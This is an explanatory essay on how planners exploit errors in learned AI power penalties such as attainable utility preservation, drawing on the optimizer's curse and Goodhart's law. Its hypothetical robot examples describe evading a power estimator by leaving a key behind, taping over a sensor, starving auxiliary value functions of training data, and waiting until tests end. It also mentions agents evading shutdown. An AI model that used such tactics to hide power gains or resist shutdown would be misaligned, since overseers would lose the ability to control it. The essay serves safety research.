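# How optimization exploits errors in learned estimates of an AI system's power

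## Power penalties and the estimates they depend on

A power penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when an action changes how much the agent could achieve. The idea comes from a long-standing worry in AI safety research that an agent with almost any goal does better with more resources, more options and less risk of shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for agents that act perfectly. In many environments where shutdown or destruction is possible, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and stay running. A designer who can't list everything the agent must leave alone might still be able to penalize it for gaining power.

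The main example is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. Its penalty depends on how well the agent could achieve goals it is not pursuing. Outside toy environments nobody can calculate this exactly, so the agent has to learn estimates. A planner, meaning whatever selects actions or policies by their score, then looks for high task reward and a low estimated penalty. It may search through plans explicitly or be the product of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A plan can get a low estimated penalty by gaining little power or by gaining power that the estimates miss.

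### States, actions and Q-functions

For a cleaning robot in an office hallway, the state is its situation at one moment (where it stands, which doors are locked, what it is carrying). Waiting and rolling into the kitchen are actions, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now gets the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

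Suppose the robot is one step from the kitchen, the reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step it spends there, and γ = 0.9. If the robot sets off now and stays in the kitchen, its discounted total is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If it waits one step first, the total is 8.1. These totals are values of the Q-function for the kitchen reward, where Q(s, a) is the discounted total the agent gets by taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on.

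The largest Q-value in a state is the optimal value of that state, here 9. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) also calls this value the attainable utility of the reward function, a fitting name because the value measures how well the agent could do at a goal if it tried.

Now suppose a caretaker offers the robot a master key, which it can take only at this moment. A second reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step in the storeroom, which is locked and also one step away. One step later, the robot's attainable utility for the kitchen is 9 whether or not it took the key. For the storeroom, it is 9 with the key and 0 without it. "Power" here means average attainable utility over many reward functions. This example uses two to stand in for many, so the robot's power is 9 with the key and 4.5 without it.

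*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* starts from the same average and then adjusts it. The agent has no control over the reward for the state it is already in, and the raw average usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so Turner and colleagues subtract the first and rescale the rest:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where V is the optimal value for the reward function R. If each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, a dead end scores 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places scores 2/3, the expected maximum of two such draws.

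### The AUP penalty

AUP does not compute that average directly. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent is not asked to pursue and which serve only to gauge what it could achieve. Each has its own auxiliary Q-function. The penalty compares every action with the no-op, the action of doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The kitchen value is 8.1 whether the robot takes the key or does nothing, so the kitchen term is zero. The storeroom value is 8.1 with the key and 0 without it, so the penalty for taking the key is 8.1.

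On its own that number means little, because multiplying an auxiliary reward by ten multiplies its Q-values by ten and changes nothing about the agent's abilities. *Conservative Agency* therefore divides by a scale term. If the auxiliary rewards are all positive, a natural choice is the sum of the Q-values of the no-op. The reward the agent then optimizes is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

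with R the task reward and λ the penalty weight. In the hallway the scale is 8.1 + 0, so taking the key costs exactly λ. An action after which no auxiliary reward is attainable at all also costs λ, because the penalty then equals the scale. The 2020 version drops the scale term and divides by the number of auxiliary functions, so values of λ from the two papers are not comparable.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in attainable utility as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from evading shutdown. If its operators are about to switch it off, evading them raises its attainable utility. Penalizing the absolute change gives evasion a large penalty, while accepting shutdown incurs no penalty because the no-op also leads to shutdown.

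The absolute values also tie the penalty to power. The change in a sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute changes, so if the exact penalty is small, the action has barely changed the average attainable utility over the auxiliary set compared with doing nothing. An action can still be penalized without changing the average if it helps with one goal and hurts another by the same amount. Actions that are easy to undo incur small penalties. Turner and colleagues show in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within *k* steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, attainable utility differs between the states by at most (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ). When γ = 0.9 and *k* = 1, this bound is 1, while attainable utility can be as high as 10.

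### Where learning enters

Every Q in these formulas is an optimal Q-function, which assumes that the agent acts optimally after the action being evaluated. In a gridworld with a few dozen states, an agent can approximate this function using Q-learning. It keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After every step, it moves the entry for the action it just took in the previous state towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. The agents in *Conservative Agency* used Q-learning to learn their auxiliary Q-functions while they learned the task.

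An appendix to that paper proves that the penalty computed this way converges to the exact one. The proof relies on the fact that, with N auxiliary reward functions, the penalty is within ε of its true value if every learned Q-value is within ε/(2N) of its true value. But convergence requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and the error bound requires accurate Q-values in every state, including those the agent has hardly seen.

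Neither condition holds in a large environment. The 2020 paper tested AUP in SafeLife, a game-like test suite with billions of states, so a neural network has to estimate the Q-values of most states from its experience of others. Turner and colleagues call the learned function a "stand-in" for the optimal one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists the need to compute optimal auxiliary Q-functions among the original method's key limitations.

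Other measures of power have the same difficulty. The best-known is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, or the maximum information the actions could carry about those readings. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested penalizing empowerment three years before AUP. However, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes channel capacity as "notoriously expensive to compute", and researchers usually approximate it.

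Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested one approximation in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. It estimates a variant of empowerment that uses the agent's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. Their agents read and write text, so one situation can be worded in many ways and simple counting doesn't work. The method instead trains networks to score how well a later observation fits the present one, with and without knowledge of the action taken. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In a text gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, both small enough to calculate the true value directly, the rank correlation between estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. Song and colleagues add that training on a finite number of comparison samples can bias the estimate. A correlation in that range is respectable for a monitoring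 tool, but the estimate still puts some states in the wrong order, and no agent in these tests was trying to score well on it.

A planner under a power penalty is trying to score well on it. Call the penalty computed from true optimal Q-functions the exact penalty P, and the one computed from learned Q-functions the estimated penalty P̂. The penalty error *e* is P̂ − P, so a negative error is an underestimate. With the scale term left aside, the planner maximizes the discounted sum over time of

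R − λP̂ = (R − λP) − λe

The bracket on the right is the objective the designer intended. The remaining term is an unintended result of learning, and wherever *e* is negative it acts as a bonus that grows with λ.

In the hallway example, suppose λ is 0.5 and taking the key adds 0.2 in task reward because it speeds up the cleaning, while waiting adds nothing. For this step alone, the exact score for taking the key is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the robot should leave it. But if the robot has almost never held a key in training, its learned storeroom value after taking one might be 1.0 instead of 8.1. The estimated penalty would then drop to 1.0, an error of −7.1. Dividing this estimated penalty by the scale of 8.1 and multiplying by λ gives about 0.06, so the score rises to +0.14 and the robot takes the key.

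Not every error in the Q-functions has this effect. If the learned kitchen values were too low by 2 for both actions, the error would cancel in the difference, leaving the penalty before scaling unchanged. But the scale would shrink from 8.1 to 6.1, which would somewhat increase the scaled penalty for the key. An accurate penalty requires a good estimate of the difference in value between acting and doing nothing, plus a sensible scale, and a Q-function can be quite accurate on average without providing these.

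### A wrong measure and a wrong estimate

A power penalty can also fail with perfect Q-functions. If the key in the example instead hangs on a hook and will still be there tomorrow, a robot that does nothing now can take it at the next step. Its storeroom value after the no-op is then 7.29, and the penalty for taking the key falls from 8.1 to 0.81. The penalty is small because the formula compares single steps, and a one-step delay lowers the value only slightly. Turner and colleagues describe the same failure for an agent that can disable its own off-switch. With two steps left before shutdown, disabling it incurs a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default γ of 0.996. They address this by simulating several further steps of inaction after both the action and the no-op before comparing Q-values.

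A deeper complaint about AUP is that it tracks the robot's abilities, whereas a broken vase is bad because its owner loses abilities. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, raised this with Turner, who agreed that AUP uses the robot's abilities largely for convenience, since a human's possible actions are hard to write down. Turner also argued that as long as people can still correct the robot, preserving its abilities keeps theirs above some minimum level. That argument seems right for vases but weaker for an agent that manipulates the people who would correct it, and Turner said in the same interview that AUP helps little in that case.

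Philosophers and theorists have criticized the definition of power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that seeking power, in the sense of the ability to achieve many goals, is compatible with a selfless wish to benefit humanity, so it is not the same as the disempowerment people fear. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) rejects any measure of power that depends on a distribution over reward functions, calling this dependence a "known weak point" of the power-seeking theorems. Such a measure assigns maximal power to a dead end if the distribution puts all the reward there.

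Empowerment is defined without a reward function, but a penalty on lost empowerment can miss some damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent could destroy a vase and keep the same empowerment. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner says that none of the approaches in it reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

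All of these faults are in the exact penalty, so more training data would not fix them. From here on, we consider errors in the learned penalty that allow plans the exact penalty would have prevented. In an environment small enough to solve, we can distinguish the two kinds of failure by replacing the learned Q-functions with the true ones and running the planner again. The robot that accepted the caretaker's key now refuses it, but the robot beside the hook may behave as before, because its fault is in the exact penalty.

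Whether a learned Q-function underestimates an agent's power depends on whether that power includes policies the agent doesn't know about. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* notes that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say you have the power to win. Optimal Q-functions count every such policy. A learned Q-function that leaves them out is too low compared with the one in the exact penalty, but it better reflects what the agent can do today. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about. For a safety penalty, optimal Q-functions still seem the better standard for measuring errors, because an agent may acquire something now, such as a key, and learn how to use it later.

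## Why choosing the best-scoring plan favours underestimated penalties

In the hallway example, one badly wrong value made the penalty for the master key look too small. An error like this makes a plan more likely to score best, so the plan a planner chooses tends to look safer than it is. This happens even if errors make plans look too dangerous about as often as too safe across all the plans compared, as may well be the case.

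Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest case, which has three options, all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, and because the chosen option is worth zero, the average disappointment is also 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

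Real differences in value between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in their simulation of three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. When Δ is one standard deviation of the estimates, the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When Δ is two standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time.

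Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks an option with such an estimate. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero.

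### The same argument for a penalty

Write S for a plan's exact score, the one it would get with the exact penalty, and *e* for its penalty error. The planner then ranks plans by the estimated score S − λe. Let *b* be the plan with the best exact score and *c* the plan the planner chooses. By definition,

S(c) − λe(c) ≥ S(b) − λe(b), and S(b) ≥ S(c)

and therefore e(c) ≤ e(b).

The penalty error of the chosen plan *c* is never higher than that of the best plan *b*. Because the exact scores alone determine which plan is *b*, selection has no effect on its error. If the estimates are unbiased, e(b) therefore averages zero and e(c) averages zero or less. This is the proof in Ben-Haim's notes with the sign reversed, since a favourable error in a penalty is an underestimate. By the same inequalities, a worse plan can displace the best one only if their penalty errors differ by at least the gap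 in exact score divided by λ.

Suppose exact scores and λ-weighted penalty errors are independent of each other and across plans, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Estimated scores then have variance 2. Because exact scores and errors vary equally, half of any estimated score is error on average.

| Plans compared | Estimated score of the chosen plan | Its exact score | Exact score with a perfect penalty |
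|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Comparing more plans widens the gap between the chosen plan's estimated and exact scores, but it also raises the exact score. A planner that compares 1,000 plans ends up with a better plan, by the designer's standard, than one that compares ten. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, credits Scott Garrabrant with the general observation that if a proxy and the true value are positively correlated and jointly normal, picking the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high true value. Under these assumptions, the optimizer's curse makes the chosen plan fall short of its estimate but does not make it disastrous.

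The disappointment still matters to anyone who uses the estimated penalty to judge safety. Suppose that half the variance in exact score comes from task reward and half from the exact penalty, and that the two are independent. Among 1,000 plans, the chosen plan's λ-weighted estimated penalty is on average 3.44 below that of a typical plan, but its exact penalty is only 1.15 below, so two thirds of the apparent reduction is error. A deployment rule that accepts plans below some estimated penalty would therefore accept plans that gain more power than the threshold suggests.

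The example also assumes that every estimate is equally noisy. *Goodhart's Curse* describes a choice between five actions worth 10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2, and five worth −20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate belongs to a bad action about nine times in ten. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore gives about −17 on average, compared with −5 for choosing at random. So if power estimates are much noisier for some plans than for others, choosing the best-scoring plan can be worse than choosing at random, even when every estimate is unbiased.

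Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. In the Gaussian example, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change which plan the planner chooses. In Arbital's example, the correction could change the choice if somebody knows which estimates are noisy. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. According to Arbital, a wide search would also tend to find any flaws in the prior or in the estimates of variance. This seems the harder problem for a learned power penalty, because the noise in its estimates is hardest to measure for the plans with the least training data.

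### Raising the penalty weight

If the planner is choosing plans whose penalties are underestimated, raising λ to penalize power more heavily also magnifies the underestimates, because λ multiplies both the exact penalty and the error in its estimate.

Suppose task reward, exact penalty and penalty error are independent, each with variance 1, and the planner compares 1,000 plans. When λ = 1, the chosen plan's exact penalty is on average 1.87 below that of a typical plan, and the estimate of that penalty is on average 1.87 too low. Error accounts for a third of the plan's advantage in estimated score. When λ = 10, both figures rise to 2.29 and error accounts for nearly half of the advantage, while the chosen plan's task reward falls from 1.87 above average to 0.23 above.

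The heavier penalty reduces power somewhat here, but it also makes the underestimate larger, and no value of λ removes it. In the limit of large λ, the planner ignores the task and picks the plan with the lowest estimated penalty, so the proportion of error depends only on how much penalty errors vary compared with how much exact penalties vary.

With AUP, a high enough λ usually stops the agent from acting, because it can always do nothing and incur no penalty. In Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments, the agent became more conservative when the final penalty weight was raised from 0.1 to 0.5, and stopped moving at higher values. At lower values of λ, the agent acts when the extra task reward exceeds λ times the estimated penalty. Some actions pass this test because their exact penalty is small, and others because their penalty was underestimated.

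In the hallway, the exact penalty keeps the robot from taking the key at any λ above 0.2. With the underestimate, the robot takes the key unless λ exceeds 1.62. A designer could raise λ that far, but the robot would then also refuse harmless actions whose rewards are small. If the learned values had been the same with and without the key, no penalty weight would have stopped the robot from taking it.

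### Errors inside the AUP formula

The argument so far treats the penalty as one number with one error. In AUP, the errors come from the learned Q-values, and each part of the formula changes these errors differently.

Suppose an action leaves an auxiliary value unchanged, but the learned difference from the no-op has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The penalty takes the absolute value of this difference, so positive and negative noise both produce a penalty, which averages about 0.80σ. For an action with a true difference of 2σ, the average estimate is 2.02σ, so there is almost no upward bias. Noise therefore narrows the average gap between harmless and power-gaining actions from 2σ to 1.22σ, and a smaller error can close it. The inequality e(c) ≤ e(b) still holds, but e(b) no longer averages zero, so the chosen plan's penalty may be overestimated.

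Using more auxiliary reward functions helps if their errors are independent. Turner and colleagues used 30 by default in their gridworlds. For a harmless action, independent noise would then add about 24σ to the summed penalty, but that amount would vary between actions by only about 3.3σ. Most of the noise would therefore raise the penalty for acting at all rather than favour particular actions. Independence is a strong assumption, though. For example, a robot that has never used a key is likely to underestimate the key's value for every goal behind a locked door.

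The penalty depends on the difference between the estimated values of an action and the no-op, so any error the two estimates share cancels, as it did for the kitchen values. If the errors are only partly correlated, with the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, this is a fifth of the variance of either error.

An error in the no-op's value alone affects the estimated penalty of every other action in that state. Suppose the learned value of doing nothing is too high by 3. An action that actually raises attainable utility by 3 then gets an estimated penalty of zero, and an action that changes nothing gets a penalty of 3. The error can reverse the order of the two actions because the penalty is an absolute value. If it were a signed difference, the error would shift both penalties equally and preserve their order.

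The no-op always has a penalty of zero, whether the Q-functions are exact or learned, because the formula compares it with itself. It is therefore the only option whose penalty has no error. Suppose λ = 1, and each of several actions earns 1 more than doing nothing but has an exact penalty of 3. The planner should do nothing. If the penalty errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, a single action looks better than the no-op about 2% of the time. With ten such actions, at least one looks better 21% of the time, and with a hundred, 90%. Having more plans to choose from makes the outcome worse here, because the best option is the only one whose penalty can't be underestimated. Experiments on stronger search have to distinguish this kind of case from the milder Gaussian one.

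With the scale term of the 2019 version, doubling every Q-value leaves the penalty unchanged. Adding a positive constant to every Q-value increases the scale but not the differences between Q-values, so the penalty shrinks.

Such overestimates are plausible because Q-learning, which updates towards the highest learned value in the next state, is also subject to the optimizer's curse. If five actions are equally good and their learned values have independent normal noise, the highest learned value is too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average. More experience reduces the noise in a small table of values, but in a large environment the agent may never get enough.

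An overestimate of the no-op's value can shrink both the difference and the ratio. Suppose the robot's learned storeroom value is correct for having the key but is 4 instead of 0 for doing nothing, perhaps because its training included some unlocked storerooms. The measured gain from the key falls from 8.1 to 4.1, and the scale rises from 8.1 to 12.1, so the scaled penalty drops from 1 to 0.34. With λ at 0.5, the weighted penalty is 0.17, which is less than the 0.2 the key adds in task reward, so the robot takes the key.

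The 2020 version avoids this problem because it has no scale term, but without one, proportional errors in the Q-values change the penalty by the same proportion. If a network halves every Q-value, it also halves the penalty.

**The floor at zero.** A sum of absolute values cannot be negative, so the estimate can fall below the exact penalty by at most the whole of the exact penalty. At any one step, the worst an underestimate can do is switch the penalty off, and a plan with no exact penalty cannot benefit from one. (The scale must stay positive for this to hold. A learned scale below zero would turn the penalty into a reward.)

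A signed penalty, which penalizes gains in power and rewards losses, has no such floor. An error could then make a useless plan look like a large sacrifice of power, and the planner might choose it for that reward alone. Clipping the signed estimate at zero would prevent this. But a floor doesn't help much when only the exact penalty kept the planner from choosing a plan, as with the caretaker's key.

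### A simulation with no gains to find

The results above all follow from assumed errors. The clearest recent measurement of the curse comes from a different field and involves no power penalty. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied computer models that assign refugees to cities. Earlier researchers had trained models to predict which refugees would find work in which cities, chosen the assignment with the highest predicted employment, and used the models' own predictions to estimate the improvement at 22% to 75%.

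Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version of this problem in which no improvement was possible. It had 43 locations, and the simulated refugees matched published statistics on age, education, country of origin and other traits. Half of each person's chance of employment depended on those traits and half on the location, with no interaction between the two, so every assignment that filled all the locations had the same expected employment rate. The training data came from random assignments, and the prediction models were accurate, stable and well calibrated. But evaluating the optimized assignments with such models showed gains of around 60%.

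The simulation shows only that the earlier method could produce estimated gains of that size when there were none, not that the real programmes achieved nothing. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the original teams developed new estimates of its gains that do not rely on a prediction model. Evaluating optimized decisions with a model is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two relied on a model to evaluate the result, and 35 used the same model they had optimized against.

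A natural safeguard is to train a second model on separate data and use it to evaluate the chosen plan. This works if the errors are random noise, because the noise that helped the plan score well in the first dataset is unlikely to recur in the second. Bastani and colleagues show that it fails when both models are biased in the same way.

Their simplest example has a treatment that can take any strength from 0 to 1. Suppose the benefit rises steadily to its maximum at a strength of 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. A straight line through the origin fits this closely over the whole range, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum benefit. The line keeps rising to the end, so the optimizer chooses a strength of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the maximum and the actual benefit is zero. A second line fitted to new data would make the same prediction. The loss goes well beyond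 disappointment, because the optimizer passed over a good treatment.

For a power penalty, the equivalent safeguard would be a second set of auxiliary Q-functions trained on fresh experience. It would catch a penalty that was low by chance, but not one that was low because both sets lacked the same kind of experience. Bastani and colleagues also point out that methods for preventing overfitting push estimates towards zero where data are scarce. If this shrinks the learned difference between a rare action and the no-op, the estimated penalty shrinks too, which favours rare ways of gaining power even before the planner starts to choose.

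## Four ways a learned penalty can stop tracking power

A second set of Q-functions exposes a penalty that came out low by chance, but not one that both sets get wrong for the same reason. Which check or repair works depends on the kind of error the planner has found. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such errors into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial classes. It defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy because of optimization. The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. For a power penalty, the goal is a low exact penalty and the proxy is a low estimated one. The paper offers definitions and small models rather than experiments, and it doesn't discuss power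 penalties, so the penalty examples here are hypothetical.

In the regressional case, the estimate equals the exact penalty plus noise, so a planner that favors low estimates also favors plans whose penalties are underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse again. Suppose the robot can reach the kitchen by two corridors with equal exact penalties. If the left one has a lower learned penalty only because of a few unusual training runs, the robot still goes left. Scoring the chosen plan again with the second set of Q-functions tests for this error. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post in which Garrabrant introduced the four classes, recommends the same kind of check.

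In the extremal case, the planner selects a plan outside the range where designers fitted the estimate. The fitted formula may leave out terms that hardly mattered within that range, or the world may work differently beyond it. Suppose robots in training carried up to three keys, each key opened one storeroom, and the network learned that every key adds the same amount of value. A tenth key might complete a set that opens the whole building. A second network trained on the same range would probably make the same mistake, so a better test for extremal error is to confine the planner to plans within that range. Extremal errors then disappear, but noise still produces underestimates.

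### Changing a sign of power without changing the power

The causal Goodhart effect occurs when someone sees a proxy and a goal move together, then changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In a learned penalty, the proxy may be any feature that the network relies on as a sign of power.

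Suppose the storeroom has an electronic lock. When the caretaker grants a robot access, he sets the lock to admit it and also hands it a spare key. In training, every robot with a key could get in, and no robot without a key could. The network estimates each action's value from the sensor readings expected to follow it, and it has learned to infer storeroom access from a key in the gripper. Now the robot asks for access but leaves the key on the caretaker's desk. The lock still admits it, so its storeroom value is 8.1, compared with 0 if it had done nothing. The network estimates both values as 0 because the gripper is empty. With λ at 0.5 and a task reward of 0.2 for having access, the exact score is −0.3 and the estimated score is +0.2. If the robot had also taken the key, its access would have been the same, but both scores would have been −0.3.

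Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal effects by the point at which someone intervenes:

- **Metric manipulation** changes the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters test scores. Leaving the key on the desk is of this kind if we treat the key as the proxy, and so is overwriting the stored estimate.
- **Intermediary intervention** changes something on the causal path from the goal to the proxy. If a green light showed that the lock would admit the robot, and the network relied on the light, the robot could cover it.
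- **Shared cause intervention** changes something that affects both. A robot might persuade the caretaker to grant it access on every shift. Whether it has a key in its gripper would then depend only on whether it had put the key down, and would no longer indicate access.

The absolute value in the AUP formula blocks one version of the trick. If the robot has access and a key and then puts the key down, its estimated storeroom value falls from 8.1 to 0, and AUP penalizes that fall as heavily as a rise. But the robot can avoid this penalty by taping over its gripper sensor while the gripper is empty and then taking the key. The sensor reading doesn't change at either step, so neither action incurs an estimated penalty.

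According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a causal effect disappears if one samples cases in which the proxy already has a favourable value, instead of acting to produce that value. In the storeroom example, the designer would compare robots that never received a key with robots that asked for access and left the key behind. The network gives both groups the same estimate because their grippers are empty. If the storeroom door opens only for the robots that left the key behind, the error is causal, since noise would affect both groups.

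In the same post, Garrabrant wrote that he couldn't think of a good AI example and that AI systems could easily avoid causal errors. Later experiments make this hard to accept, although none of them involves a power penalty. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examined reward functions learned from preferences on three benchmark tasks. The learned rewards had high test accuracy, but optimizing them produced poor policies, even with large amounts of data.

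*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory. The experiment shows a learned policy pursuing something that had only correlated with reward in training, but it doesn't show an agent altering a sign of power to lower a penalty.

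### An agent that expects the error

An adversarial effect requires a party with an aim of its own, which could be a person, another AI system, or the penalized agent itself if training has given it a goal its designers didn't intend. Suppose access to the storeroom would serve such a goal, and the robot knows that the estimator relies on the gripper sensor. The robot leaves the key on the desk, as in the causal example, but now it does so because it expects that the estimator won't detect the access.

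An agent like this could also influence what the auxiliary Q-functions learn, since they learn from the agent's own experience. If the agent avoids using keys throughout training, the Q-functions may never learn how useful keys are. The estimated penalty for taking a key would then still be too low when the agent finally takes one.

Manheim and Garrabrant model a related case, in which an agent selects some of the possible states before a regulator selects among them. Their model uses normal distributions, but a binary example is simpler. Suppose each plan's penalty is equally likely to be too low or too high and, independently, the plan is equally likely to help or hurt the agent's hidden aim. The agent submits only the helpful plans whose penalties are too low and the harmful plans whose penalties are too high. Half the submitted plans help the agent, so the batch as a whole does not appear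 to favour it. But if the designer accepts only plans whose penalties are too low, every accepted plan helps the agent.

To test for an adversarial effect, researchers could change what the agent believes about the estimator without changing the estimator. They might falsely tell the robot that the estimator relies on the light above the door. A robot that plans using its beliefs about the estimator would cover the light and might carry the key openly. A robot that only ranks plans by estimated score would keep leaving the key behind, because that plan still scores best.

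A negative result would be weak evidence. The agent might not believe the information, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. They also expect the four effects to appear roughly in order as optimization increases, with regressional effects first and adversarial effects last. A penalty that looks reliable under weak search may therefore not have been tested on the harder cases.

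### When blind search finds the same plan

A planner with no model of the estimator can find the same plan by trying many plans and keeping the one that scores best. On a broad reading of Manheim and Garrabrant, this is already adversarial. Their adversarial class includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them for the reward. In their model, a regulator adds a metric to an agent's original goal, and the agent maximizes the sum. A planner that maximizes task reward minus an estimated penalty also fits this description.

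This reading would make every failure of a learned penalty adversarial, so the label would distinguish nothing. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the class is too broad to be very useful. It seems better to reserve "adversarial" for cases where an agent chooses a plan because it expects the estimator to misjudge it. Blind search doesn't meet this condition. Arbital similarly contrasts an evil genie looking for loopholes with an optimizer that only looks for high scores, which often occur where the proxy is wrong.

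*On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (Mind, 2017), a comment on Arbital's entry, compares the problem to adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted until a neural network gives the wrong output. The procedure that adjusts them only has to improve a score, so the word "adversarial" can be misleading.

In a mixed case, a search that isn't adversarial in the narrower sense selects a policy that is. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough search space is bound to contain some adversarial strategies. A planner that searches over policies rather than single actions may blindly select a policy that models the estimator and plans around it.

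The harm is the same whether blind search or the robot's own aim led it to leave the key behind. But if designers retrain the network to recognise access without a key, blind search no longer benefits from this plan and has to come across another error. An agent with its own aim would look for another error deliberately, and might wait to use it until the designers had finished their tests.

### One failure in two classes

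The storeroom failure also shows that one plan can belong to more than one class. No robot in training had access and an empty gripper at the same time, so the failure is extremal as well as causal. The sensor readings look ordinary, though, so whether the plan left the training range depends on whether we describe that range by sensor readings or by the full state of the office.

Demski and Garrabrant find the same ambiguity in wireheading, where an agent takes control of its own reward signal. It may be extremal, because the behaviour lies far outside the usual range, or causal, because it breaks the link between the signal and the desired behaviour. They leave open whether wireheading belongs in a class of its own.

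An adversarial effect always works through one of the other three effects. The agent can exploit noise, push the system into unfamiliar states or interfere with a causal link. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim wrote that all failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. A full diagnosis of an adversarial failure therefore needs one of the other three labels to describe the error, as well as "adversarial" to explain why an agent exploited it.

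### Which errors more data would reduce

More data reduces random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found results consistent with this in learned reward models, which score a language model's answers. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to predict its preferences. For smaller models of a fixed size, training on more comparisons led to answers that the large model scored higher and to weaker Goodhart effects. Smaller models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

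Correcting an extremal error requires new data from the states the planner might reach and a model that can represent what happens there. In Bastani and colleagues' treatment example, a straight line could not represent the sudden drop at full strength, no matter how many patients the researchers added.

Addressing causal errors requires data in which the correlate and the power vary separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) illustrates this with another maze experiment. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent rewarded for both keys and chests behaves much like one rewarded only for chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, rewarding keys usually leads the agent to take long detours. Levels of the first kind, however many there were, would give little evidence of which goal an agent had learned.

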